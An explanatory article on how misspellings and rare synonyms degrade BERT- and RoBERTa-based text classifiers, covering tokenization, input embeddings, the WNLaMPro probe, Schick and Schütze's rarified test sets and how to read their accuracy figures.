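# How misspellings and rare synonyms affect text classifiers, and what better word representations repair

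## How a text classifier reads words

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a news item by topic, a film review as positive or negative, or an email as spam or not. Since 2018, many classifiers have been neural networks built on BERT, a language model from Google, or RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook researchers trained in 2019. Both models are now old, and small compared with the generative models that followed. Classifiers built on them do well on ordinary prose, but they can change their answer when someone misspells a single word or replaces it with an uncommon synonym, even when a human reader would not. Researchers have tried to find out where in the model these errors arise, and whether better numerical representations of the affected words correct them.

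*BERTRAM* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) uses test items with rare synonyms and misspellings. In a news item about the software company Symantec, "improve" became "meliorate", and in a sentence about smart people and the answers they give, "answers" became "ansers". Neither change affects the correct label, because the label depends on the text's meaning. "Meliorate" means "improve", and "ansers" leaves little doubt about the intended word. The assumption that an alteration preserves the label can fail, though. One wrong letter turns "not" into "now", and even a human reader may then take a complaint for praise.

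The difference between how people and classifiers read words matters most when someone can exploit it. Content moderation and spam filtering rely on classifiers, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes misspellings that writers design to evade filters while remaining readable to people, such as "cl0sed" with a zero. Most misspellings are innocent, though, and they are common on social media, blogs and forums. A moderation system that fails on misspelled words will therefore also misjudge people who merely type carelessly. Rare synonyms are less of a tool for deliberate evasion, but moderation systems still need to recognize threats that contain them.

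### From letters to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a sentence such as "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", a news line from Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, must first be converted into entries from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 subword tokens, each either a whole word or a piece of one.

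A program called a tokenizer separates the words and punctuation marks, then processes each word on its own by a rule that Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*, call longest-match-first. *LoPT* (2025) describes the rule as a loop that finds the longest vocabulary entry matching the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats with the remaining letters. If nothing matches, the tokenizer inserts an "unknown" token. In the example, "rejects" and "boycott" have their own entries and stay whole. "Lamb" has no entry, and a tutorial from OpenGenus shows it split into "la" and "##mb", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. The eight words and full stop become ten tokens, and the tokenizer adds a classification token at the front and a separator at the end.

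RoBERTa's tokenizer works in the other direction, starting from the smallest units and merging neighbouring ones pair by pair, according to a table computed beforehand from a large body of text. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 units built up from single bytes, so it can represent any string and needs no unknown token. Both tokenizers turn "ansers" into a sequence of tokens that the model can process.

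The model then looks up each token in a table that stores one vector, called the input embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT ("base") and 1,024 in the larger ("large"). In BERT base, the table's 30,000 rows of 768 numbers make 23 million, about a fifth of the model's 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The model adds two further vectors, one for the token's position and one for whether it is in the first or second of two sentences, but only the input embedding depends on which token it is. A token has the same input embedding wherever it appears, so the "la" at the start of "lamb" has the same one as the "la" in "à la carte".

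The model's layers, 12 in BERT base and 24 in BERT large, turn a token's input embedding into its contextual representation. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position by mixing in the vectors from all the other positions, with weights calculated from the vectors themselves. This operation is called self-attention. The vector from the last layer is the token's contextual representation. "Call" has one input embedding, but its contextual representation in "German call to boycott" differs from the one in "a missed phone call". Google's announcement, *Open Sourcing BERT*, contrasts this with older methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which produce a single vector per word. BERT's layers use the words on both the left and the right, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still describes it as the most widely used model of that design. The mixing can also compensate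 for a poor input embedding, since "boycott British" narrows down what the next word can be, though only experiments can show how often it does.

The label comes from a single contextual representation, the one at the classification token in front, which after training serves as a summary of the whole text. Call it C. For each possible label k the classifier has a vector W_k of the same length, multiplies C and W_k entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

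p_k = exp(C · W_k) / Σ_j exp(C · W_j)

The classifier chooses the label with the highest probability. With four news topics and BERT base, the vectors W_k contain 3,072 numbers, a tiny addition to the model. Given the labels world, sports, business and science, most people would choose "world" for the sentence about lamb, though "business" is not absurd. Suppose the classifier gives "world" a probability of 0.7 and "business" 0.25. Altering a word will almost always shift these probabilities a little, but the answer changes only if another label overtakes "world". So a classifier may still be right when a word is altered, either because its layers compensated for the change or because the rest of the text was enough to determine the label.

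### Pretraining and fine-tuning

All these numbers come from training, which has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs only unlabeled text. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They did not mask every picked token because the mask token never appears when the model is in use, and they did not want the model to depend on it. With "boycott" masked in the example, "ban" would be a reasonable guess and "sing" a poor one. Each poor guess leads to a small correction of the parameters, including the input embeddings. Training includes no definitions, so a word's vector takes whatever values helped with such guesses, and a rare word's vector has had few corrections.

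In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer starts from the pretrained parameters, adds the label vectors W_k, and trains everything together on texts with known labels. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times for each of their classification tasks, and starting from the pretrained model, any result in their paper took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Because fine-tuning takes so little computation, many classifiers share the same few pretrained models, and therefore the same input embeddings. Fine-tuning can adjust those embeddings, but the labelled texts provide no information about how to adjust the embedding of a token that doesn't appear in them.

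BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining data and method. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words), which together make up 16 gigabytes of text. For RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues added 63 million news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a set of story-like web texts, for a total of more than 160 gigabytes. They also trained on larger batches and dropped BERT's second pretraining task, which was to judge whether two passages belonged together.

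Most of RoBERTa's improvement over BERT came from changes other than the tenfold increase in training text. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, BERT large scored 93.7%, and RoBERTa scored 95.3% when trained on the original 16 gigabytes. Using all the text for the same number of training steps raised the score by 0.3 percentage points to 95.6%, and training for five times as many steps raised it to 96.4%.

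### The datasets and the measure

Five labelled datasets turn up again and again in work on altered words.

- MNLI consists of 433,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, drew the first sentences from ten genres, among them fiction, travel guides and telephone calls, and paid people to write the second.
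- AG's News contains the titles and short descriptions of news articles in four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, assembled this version, with 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing.
- DBPedia, in the version by the same three researchers, has 560,000 training items in 14 classes such as company, artist and village; each item is the title and abstract of a Wikipedia article.
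- SST-2 asks for the sentiment, positive or negative, of single sentences from film reviews. It is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a widely used collection of tests for language models.
- IMDb asks the same of whole film reviews. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, its official name, has 25,000 strongly worded reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing.

Changing one word is more likely to affect classification in some of these datasets than in others. An IMDb review usually makes its point several times, whereas the sentiment of an SST-2 sentence may depend on one adjective. DBPedia's texts come from Wikipedia, as does most of BERT's pretraining text, so BERT has very likely seen many of them before, without the labels.

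Accuracy is the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly, and what counts as poor accuracy depends on the dataset. Random guessing scores 50% when there are two equally common labels, 25% on AG's News and about 7% on DBPedia. High accuracy can also be hard to interpret, because people disagree about some of the labels. MNLI pairs "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", and the official label is neutral, but one of the four people who checked the pair thought the second sentence followed from the first. Williams and colleagues had several people label some of the pairs, and individual judgements agreed with the majority 88.7% of the time.

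Average accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a serious weakness. If 2% of the items contain a rare word and the classifier loses 30 percentage points on those, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which is easy to miss. Schick and Schütze note that rare words are underrepresented in the usual datasets. RoBERTa's 0.3-point gain on SST-2 from extra text is therefore very weak evidence of how that text affected its handling of rare words.

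### Choosing the substitute

Researchers who replace thousands of words with synonyms usually take the synonyms from *WordNet*, a lexical database that groups English nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into sets of synonyms, with one set for each concept. Substitution tends to go wrong when a word has several meanings and so belongs to several sets. For example, "call" shares one set with words for a demand and another with words for a telephone conversation, and a program that picks from the wrong set changes the meaning of the sentence. Schick and Schütze accepted only synonyms of a word's most frequent meaning, which removes many such errors but not all, since a sentence may use the word in a less frequent sense.

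A synonym is rare if its frequency, the number of times it occurs in a reference corpus, falls below a chosen cut-off. Schick and Schütze counted words in Wikipedia and a collection of books, and called a word rare if it occurred fewer than 100 times. Other cut-offs, such as 10 and 1,000, are also used, and results for one may not hold for another. A common word can still lack its own entry in a model's vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "lamb" into pieces.

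Sperduti and Moreo distinguish natural misspellings, which occur in real writing, from synthetic ones, which a program generates, for example by swapping two letters ("nice" to "ncie"). In a third, hybrid kind, a program takes misspellings from a list of errors people have made and inserts them into correct sentences. The kind used in a test affects what the test can show, because people make some errors more often than others.

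A random substitution leaves to chance which word to alter and what to replace it with. Zhang and colleagues enlarged their training data this way with synonyms from a WordNet-based thesaurus, randomly choosing how many words to replace and which synonym to use for each. In an adversarial substitution, someone searches the possible replacements for one that makes the model err, so the remaining accuracy reflects the worst case the search found rather than the effect of a typical alteration.

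## Why rare and misspelled words get poor vectors

English has many more words than BERT's embedding table has rows. Most common words have their own row, but the tokenizer splits most rare and misspelled words into pieces, which may be unrelated to the word's meaning. Better splitting would solve only part of the problem, because BERT can learn little about how people use a word that hardly ever occurs in its pretraining text.

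Tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split infrequent ones, so words that are split badly usually also have few training examples. These are separate causes of poor vectors, and telling them apart takes some care.

### Words cut in the wrong places

The longest-match-first rule splits words without regard to meaning. In an example from *Rare Words* (Schick and Schütze, 2020), BERT's tokenizer cuts "unicycle" into "un", "ic", "y" and "cle". A person would cut it into "uni" and "cycle" and could guess the meaning from the parts. But "un" looks like a negation, and the other three pieces have nothing to do with wheels. When Schick and Schütze had BERT complete the phrase "A unicycle is a", its most probable words were "structure", "unit" and "chain". For "A bicycle is a", they were "bicycle", "motorcycle" and "bike".

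A misspelling can produce a bad split in a word that caused no trouble before. *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost* (Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek, 2022) uses the word "misspelling" as an example. The tokenizer cuts it into "miss", "pel" and "ling". This split is no better than that of "unicycle", but it is the same every time, so training can attach a meaning to the sequence. If the second "s" and the "p" are swapped, the word becomes "mispselling" and the pieces become "mi", "sp", "sell" and "ing", none of which appear in the original split. The tokenizer starts each match where the last one ended, so one wrong letter can move all the cuts after it.

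Replacing the tokenizer in a trained model doesn't help. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) looked at "natuee", a misspelling of "nature" that BERT's tokenizer splits into "nat", "ue" and "e". When they split the text only at spaces, every misspelled word became the "unknown" token. When they split misspelled words into overlapping strings of up to six letters, those strings were unlikely to be in BERT's vocabulary.

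In *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) measured how far a misspelling moves a word's vector. They took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and misspelled them by hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. They also collected forms with repeated letters, such as "amazinggg", from Twitter. They compared BERT's vectors for the correct and misspelled forms by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When BERT splits the correct word into pieces and the misspelled form kept some of them, the average similarity was 0.58. When the correct word has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary and the misspelled form does not, the average was 0.29. As a baseline, the average similarity between a correct adjective and the word "the"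 was 0.69.

So the words with the best-trained vectors lose the most. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, then tested it on misspellings of words it had labelled correctly. It got 80% right when some of a word's pieces survived, but only 56%, not far above chance, when the word lost its own entry. RoBERTa did somewhat better, with 66% on words that had lost their entry. The test is harsh because each word stood alone. In a sentence, the other words could have made up for some of the damage.

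An older study, *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models* (Benamar, Grouin and colleagues, 2022), tested two French BERT-type models on 100 misspelled words from each of three collections: legal texts, late nineteenth-century medical articles with scanning errors, and customers' emails to an electricity company. The average similarity between the vectors of the misspelled and correct forms ranged from 0.15 to 0.39. It was lowest for the legal texts, where the correct words had their own vocabulary entries ("xonditions" for "conditions"), and highest for medical terms without their own entries. This supports Li and colleagues' finding only loosely, because the collections also differ in other ways.

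Benamar and colleagues also found that almost identical errors can have different effects. Customers who meant "cordialement" ("cordially") typed both "ccordialement" and "dcordialement". The tokenizer splits each misspelling into four pieces, and only the first piece, a single letter, differs between them. Yet the vector for "dcordialement" was closer to the correct word's vector in every model they tried. They found no rule that predicted such differences, and errors at the start of a word were not clearly more harmful than errors in the middle or at the end.

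Cosine similarity can overstate how much meaning has been recovered. When Benamar and colleagues added part-of-speech tags to the input, the similarity for the emails rose from about 0.3 to over 0.9. A tag such as "adverb" doesn't identify the intended word, so much of that increase must come from grammar rather than meaning.

Comparing split words with whole ones doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the whole words are also more frequent. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) instead compare strings on either side of the tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff. The usual algorithms add entries to the vocabulary one at a time, in order of a score based on frequency, and stop at a preset size such as 32,000. The last strings added are much like the first ones left out, but the tokenizer keeps the added strings whole and splits the others in two.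 A jump in the model's behaviour exactly at the cutoff is therefore an effect of splitting.

Lesci and colleagues measured the probability that a language model gives to a string of letters when predicting text. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, giving a string its own token raised this probability by a factor of up to 17. With WordPiece, the method behind BERT's vocabulary, the factor reached about 12. In models with 850 million parameters, it was about 2.7. An ideal model would show no difference, because the letters are the same. The experiment separates the effect of splitting a word from the effect of its rarity, but it bears on classifiers only indirectly because it tests how models predict words, not how they process words in their input.

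Splitting isn't always harmful, because a tokenizer that cuts "dogs" into "dog" and "s" lets the model reuse what it has learned about "dog". Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel found in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* that split words often, but not always, have worse vectors than whole words for judging similarity in meaning.

### Words with too little evidence

Salsify is a root vegetable, but BERT's most probable completions for "a salsify is a" were "cocktail", "toilet", "noun" and "boat". The tokenizer splits the word into "sal", "si" and "fy". Schick and Schütze point out that "salsify" has no smaller meaningful parts, so no tokenizer could split it well.

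Pretraining adjusted the input embeddings of "sal", "si" and "fy" many times, but mostly because of other words that contain them. Only sentences about salsify could have taught the layers what the three pieces mean in that order, and there were too few of those to show how people use the word. When Schick and Schütze supplied a vector learned from the word's spelling and from sentences containing it, the completions became "shrub", "flower" and "plant".

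A misspelling can be frequent. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "teh". A vocabulary built from web pages, where that typo is common, is more likely to have an entry for it than one built from edited text. If the vocabulary has that entry, the model represents "teh" as a single token and can learn from many sentences that people use it like "the". Most misspellings are rare, however, because people can misspell a word in many ways.

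### The WNLaMPro probe

Schick and Schütze built a test called WNLaMPro (WordNet Language Model Probing) to measure how BERT's handling of a word depends on its frequency. The test, which requires no fine-tuning, gives the model a short phrase with a keyword and a gap, such as "A lingonberry is a ___". The model ranks the words in its vocabulary by their probability in the gap, and the test checks how high an acceptable answer, such as "fruit" or "berry", ranks. Every acceptable answer has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary, so only the keyword can cause difficulty.

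The phrases ask about four relations:

- Antonyms, or opposites: "new is the opposite of ___".
- Hypernyms, or broader categories: "a basketball is a ___", with "game", "ball" and "sport" among the answers.
- Cohyponyms, or other members of the same category: "samosa and ___", where "pizza" and "sandwich" count as correct.
- Corruptions: "'simluation' is a misspelling of '___'". A program made these by inserting, deleting or swapping letters in frequent words that have their own entries.

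The keywords fall into three bands by frequency in a Wikipedia corpus of slightly under a billion words. Rare keywords occur fewer than 10 times, medium ones 10 to 99 times, and frequent ones at least 100 times. BERT's pretraining text was more than three times as large, so most of these words will have appeared more often there than in the Wikipedia corpus.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank. If the first acceptable answer is at rank r, the item scores 1/r, and if there is none among the first 100 words it scores 0. The mean over all N items is

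MRR = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

Suppose the highest-ranked acceptable answer is first for one keyword, fourth for another, and outside the top 100 for a third. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. Each relation has several phrasings, and Schick and Schütze counted only the best result for each keyword so that an awkward phrasing would not lower the model's score.

BERT base scored as follows:

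| Relation | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| Hypernym | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| Cohyponym | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
| Corruption | 0.020 | – | – |

Scores rise with frequency, except that rare antonyms do better than medium ones. The antonym row has only 41 rare and 59 medium adjectives, so the exception may be chance. Schick and Schütze also broke down the cohyponym results by exact frequency. For words that occur up to 256 times in the corpus, the most common range for the first acceptable answer was rank 64 to 127. Above 256 occurrences, more than half of the words had an acceptable answer in the top 16. Lack of evidence can't explain all of this difference, because the tokenizer also splits fewer of the frequent words.

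The corruption score, a mean of 0.020, is by far the lowest. BERT would get that score if it ranked the right word first in 2 cases out of 100 and never listed it in the other 98. For "resigntaion", which the tokenizer cuts into "resign", "tai" and "on", BERT's top answers were "king", "john", "son" and "death", even though the first piece is most of the right word. BERT large scored 0.062. With the same phrases and a learned vector for the misspelled word, BERT base reached 0.254, which suggests that trouble understanding phrases about misspellings doesn't fully explain the low score.

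These misspellings lower the average score for rare words. In *BERTRAM*, Schick and Schütze report that BERT base averages 0.112 on the whole rare band and 0.234 on the medium band, which starts at ten occurrences. But 2,880 of the 6,072 rare items are misspellings, and the medium band has none. Leaving them out and weighting the other relations by their number of items gives about 0.195 for rare words, 0.234 for medium ones and 0.35 for frequent ones. Genuine rare words are still harder for BERT than medium ones, but the gap is much smaller than in the published averages.

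RoBERTa large scored almost as well on the rare band (0.270) as on the medium band (0.275). Almost half of the rare items were misspelled, so it almost certainly recognised far more misspellings than BERT. This is probably partly because its pretraining text included web pages, which contain more misspellings than Wikipedia and published books.

### How much one letter disturbs

WNLaMPro dates from 2020, but misspellings change the token sequence in much the same way in newer models. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, August 2026) compares two ways of damaging a text. Character noise gives each character a set chance of being replaced by a random one, and word dropout gives each word the same chance of being deleted. They measured the damage as the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the old sequence into the new one, divided by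 the original length.

Across five tokenizer families, character noise at a 10% probability changed the token sequence 6.2 to 9.8 times as much as word dropout at the same probability. With the WordPiece tokenizer, the values were 0.72 for character noise and 0.09 for dropout. This is partly because character noise affects more words. If each letter has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, about four times its chance of being dropped. The figures for single edits are a better guide to what one typo does. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, more than the 1.0 to 1.7 changed by deleting a whole word.

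Tao and colleagues then tested nine models that turn a sentence into a vector, measuring how well the similarity between two sentences' vectors agreed with human ratings of the sentences. With 10% of the words missing, all nine models kept between 87% and 89% of their original score. With 10% of the characters replaced, they kept between 51% and 63%. The researchers also tested 18 generative models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the change in the predicted next token. Again, the models differed more from one another when characters were replaced than when words were missing.

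Much of that disagreement comes from the tokenizers, because each one splits a damaged word differently. Under character noise, the spread of the nine models' results (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 14.2%. Among models with the same tokenizer, it was 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. Models that share a tokenizer may also be alike in other ways, but Tao and colleagues also directly varied how much the noise changed the token sequence. They replaced the same share of characters in runs of 12 instead of one at a time, so the errors fell on fewer words. This halved the change in the token sequence, and the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

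They also gave four models the same further training. One of the four processes single characters instead of splitting words into pieces. With 10% character noise, it kept 70% of its score, while the other three kept 49% to 55%.

An edit's effect depends on its type as well as on the number of tokens it changes. When a word edit and a character edit changed the token sequence equally, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far. Deleting a word removes its meaning, but a misspelled word still has some usable letters.

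Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect more strictly by training 14 generative models of about a billion parameters, each with a different tokenizer but with the same architecture, the same training texts and matching starting values. They asked the models simple questions, such as the capital of France, in clean and altered forms. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise in English, the models lost between 10% and 19% of their accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. A model that read single bytes lost only 4% on spelling and grammar errors, the least of all, but 14% on the noisy questions, where the average was 15%. The English test rests on only 40 basic questions, so small differences between tokenizers mean little, but the results still show that the choice of tokenizer matters even when the rest of the training is the same.

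### A hidden word and an unlearned one

BERT has a well-trained input embedding for "answers", but the tokenizer can't find it when the word is misspelled as "ansers". The model must instead work with the vectors of whatever pieces the tokenizer produces, because it has no link from "ansers" to the embedding for "answers". The letters in "ansers" contain nearly all the information needed to make that link, and human readers use them to recognize the word.

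The rare word "meliorate" may have no familiar word to link to. It is spelled correctly, so there is no error to undo, and its spelling is almost nothing like that of "improve". A reader who has never seen it could get a hint from "ameliorate", but otherwise has to see it in use or look it up. Similarly, if a model's pretraining text contained too few sentences with "meliorate", neither a better tokenizer nor a perfect spelling checker will supply the meaning. The model needs more sentences that contain the word.

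Some words have both problems. Schick and Schütze mention "bulghur", a rare spelling of a word that isn't very common even in its usual form. A model that connects it with "bulgur" still needs to have learned what bulgur is.

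## Building a test in which the replaced words decide the answer

A simple formula shows how much overall accuracy dilutes a classifier's losses on rare and misspelled words. If q is the share of test items that contain an altered word, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on untouched items + q × accuracy on altered items

Suppose a classifier labels 92% of unaltered items and 60% of altered items correctly, and one item in ten contains an altered word. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 88.8%. That is only 3.2 points below its accuracy on unaltered items, although its accuracy on altered items is 32 points lower.

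Improvements on altered items also look smaller in the overall score. If one item in ten contained an altered word, a method that halved the loss on those items, raising their accuracy from 60% to 76%, would add 1.6 points to the overall score. If only one item in a hundred did, the method would add 0.16 points, or about 12 of the 7,600 test items in AG's News. The standard error of an accuracy of 92% on that many items is about 0.3 points, so nobody could tell the smaller gain from chance by looking at the overall score.

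The size of q depends on the text. *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* (Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that up to 15% of web search queries contain a misspelling. Edited news will have far fewer. The same problem occurs in medical imaging, where *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems with high overall accuracy that consistently miss a rare but aggressive type of cancer. The usual remedy is to report accuracy separately for the affected group, which public rankings of models rarely do.

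Reporting altered items separately still isn't enough, because many words have little influence on the label. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues inserted artificial misspellings into two collections of texts sorted by topic. Even with up to 40% of the words misspelled, the classifiers of the time lost less accuracy than expected. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that many of the misspelled words carried little information about the topic, and that the remaining words were enough to identify it. A classifier that can't extract information from any misspelled word could therefore pass a test full of misspellings. To measure how well a classifier handles altered words, a test has to alter the words that determine the label.

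### Rarification, step by step

Schick and Schütze devised a procedure that turns an ordinary labelled dataset into such a test, called a rarified dataset. The procedure requires the labelled dataset, a pretrained model as the baseline, and a dictionary of rare substitutes for words. One of their DBPedia items, shortened here, was originally "yukijiro hotaru is a japanese actor", and its class would be "artist". The words and substitutes that follow are real, but the probabilities are made up.

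Schick and Schütze first split the data into training and test sets. A text can be used for testing only if the dictionary has a rare substitute for at least one of its words. Texts with no such word go into training. Since most texts probably contain one, they also required that at least a third of the data go into training.

Next, they fine-tune the baseline on the training part, with three departures from normal practice:

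- They replace 5% of the words with the mask token, so that the classifier learns to cope with missing words.
- They write 10% of the words twice with a slash between ("actor / actor") and mask each copy with a probability of 25%. Some of the methods they wanted to test place a learned vector next to a word's original tokens, and this prepares the classifier for such pairs without teaching it to rely on the first copy.
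- They leave the input embeddings as they were after pretraining. In preliminary experiments this did no harm, and it means that a vector made to fit the pretrained model should also fit the fine-tuned one.

The fine-tuned classifier then labels all the candidates, and Schick and Schütze keep only those it labels correctly. Suppose it gives "artist", the correct label for the example, a probability of 0.97. They would then keep the example.

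Now comes the search for the words that decide the answer. The program masks each word that has a substitute, one at a time, and records the probability of the correct label. It selects the word whose masking lowers that probability the most:

selected word = argmin over w_j of p(y | x with w_j masked)

Here x is the text, y is its correct label, and w_j ranges over the words with at least one substitute. Suppose the correct label, "artist", has a probability of 0.95 when "japanese" is masked, but only 0.55 when "actor" is masked. The program selects "actor". Because "artist" is still the most probable label, the program keeps "actor" masked and looks for a second word. When "japanese" is masked as well, "artist" falls to 0.30, below "athlete" at 0.40. The answer has changed, so the search ends. If masking five words doesn't change the answer, the program discards the item.

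Finally, the program replaces each selected word with a rare substitute drawn at random from the dictionary. The test item becomes "yukijiro hotaru is a nipponese histrion", and its label remains "artist".

Rarification searches for the words that matter most to the classifier, but unlike adversarial substitution, it doesn't choose their substitutes by how much they hurt the classifier's performance. The classifier doesn't process any of the substitutes until the test set is finished.

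On average, Schick and Schütze replaced 1.38 words per item in MNLI, 1.82 in AG's News and 2.34 in DBPedia. This order is plausible because a DBPedia abstract often gives several clues to its subject's category, whereas the label of an MNLI pair can depend on a single word. The rarified datasets exclude texts with so many clues that masking five words doesn't mislead the classifier. They therefore contain an unusually high proportion of texts with only a few decisive words, so accuracy on them doesn't estimate how well a classifier would do on ordinary text with the same number of rare words.

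### Where the substitutes come from

Schick and Schütze took the synonyms from WordNet and used a software library to make sure each had the same part of speech as the word it replaced. They set the cut-off for rare words at 100 occurrences because their learned vectors had also helped with the medium band of WNLaMPro.

The misspellings come from a public list of 20 million pairs of a word and a misspelling, which Edizel and colleagues generated with a program that imitates real typing errors. They searched the logs of a search service for queries that users had corrected themselves, such as "hello worjd" changed to "hello world". From these they counted how often people typed each character in place of another, given up to three characters before it. The program then used these counts to draw a replacement for each letter of every word in a 2.7-million-word vocabulary, and most letters stayed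 the same. In Sperduti and Moreo's classification these misspellings are synthetic, although the error rates behind them are natural.

Edizel and colleagues generated misspellings for each word in proportion to the square root of its frequency, so a word that occurs 10,000 times in their corpus has 100 misspellings on the list. It probably has far fewer rare synonyms in WordNet. If every misspelling had been available as a substitute, the test would have contained few synonyms. Schick and Schütze therefore allowed misspellings for only a random 10% of the words in each sentence. The program could replace the other words only with rare synonyms.

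This limit applies to words, so the share of test items with a misspelling can be much higher than 10%. If the cut-off of 100 occurrences also applied to misspellings, as their description implies, it removed the most common typos, and the model has probably seen the remaining ones rarely or never.

### Reading the scores

The baseline's accuracy is 100% on the original test items, because Schick and Schütze dropped every item it got wrong. Its accuracy is 0% when mask tokens replace the selected words, because they kept only items for which masking changed the answer. The accuracy with the rare substitutes lies somewhere in between. A classifier that treated "histrion" exactly like "actor" would stay at 100%, and one that treated it exactly like a mask would fall to 0%.

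Schick and Schütze applied the procedure with BERT base and RoBERTa large as baselines. The misspelling subset contains every item with at least one inserted misspelling, and the synonym subset contains every item with at least one inserted synonym. BERT base with no extra vectors for rare words scored as follows.

| Dataset | All items | Misspelling subset | Synonym subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 50.5% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
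| AG's News | 56.5% | 54.8% | 61.9% |
| DBPedia | 49.3% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

Replacing one to three words on average made BERT wrong on roughly half of the items it had previously got right, so its accuracy on the rarified items fell from 100% to 50.5%. These figures are not comparable with ordinary test results, which also include items BERT gets wrong before any words are replaced. On the ordinary MNLI validation set, BERT base gets 82.7%, as Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

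Similar scores on two datasets can reflect different levels of understanding, because a classifier is more likely to pick the right label by chance when there are few labels. A classifier that treats a rare word as missing would score 0%, but BERT receives the word as a string of subword tokens, which may push it towards any label, including the right one. Suppose a classifier picked a label at random whenever it couldn't interpret a substitute. It would get a third of those items right on MNLI, which has three labels, but only one in 14 on DBPedia. Under that assumption, BERT's 50.5% on MNLI would mean that it interpreted the substitutes correctly in 26% of the items, and its 49.3% on DBPedia would mean that it did so in 45%. BERT probably doesn't pick at random, since the rest of the text tends to point to a wrong label when the decisive words are missing, but some of its correct answers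 must be due to chance.

In all three datasets, BERT did worse on the misspelling subset than on the synonym subset, by 4.3 points on MNLI, 7.1 on AG's News and 11.6 on DBPedia. This fits its very low score for misspelled words on WNLaMPro. Schick and Schütze also found that BERT's accuracy fell as they lowered the maximum frequency allowed for substitutes. But misspellings may well be among the rarest substitutes, so this result doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of misspelling.

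RoBERTa large scored 67.3% on all items of its own rarified MNLI, 68.7% on the misspelling subset and 68.4% on the synonym subset. Unlike BERT, it did no worse on misspellings than on synonyms.

### Items with both kinds of alteration

RoBERTa's accuracy on all items is lower than its accuracy on the misspelling subset or the synonym subset, even though every item contains a misspelling or a synonym. This is possible because some items contain both and so belong to both subsets. In one MNLI item, "a smart person is often correct in their answers" became "a smart person is ofttimes correct in their ansers", where "ofttimes" is a synonym and "ansers" a misspelling. If the subsets did not overlap, the overall accuracy would be an average of 68.7% and 68.4% and would lie between them.

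The figures also set a minimum for RoBERTa's accuracy on the items with both alterations. Let m be the share of all items that are in the misspelling subset, s the share in the synonym subset, and b the share in both. Every item is in at least one subset, so m + s = 1 + b. Adding up the correct answers in the two subsets counts the items with both alterations twice. If A is the accuracy on those items, then

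68.7m + 68.4s = 67.3 + bA

Schick and Schütze don't give m and s, but A is lowest when s is as large as possible, because the synonym subset has the lower score. The limit is s = 1, which makes m equal to b. Substituting these values gives

A ≥ 68.7 + 1.1/b

Since b can't exceed 1, A must be at least 69.8%. Every item has at least one replaced word, and items with both alterations have at least two, so an average of 1.38 replacements per item means that b is at most 0.38. If that average holds for RoBERTa's version of MNLI, the minimum for A rises to 71.6%. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the items have both alterations and the rest are split evenly between misspellings and synonyms. RoBERTa would then get about 73% right on the items with both and about 65% on the others.

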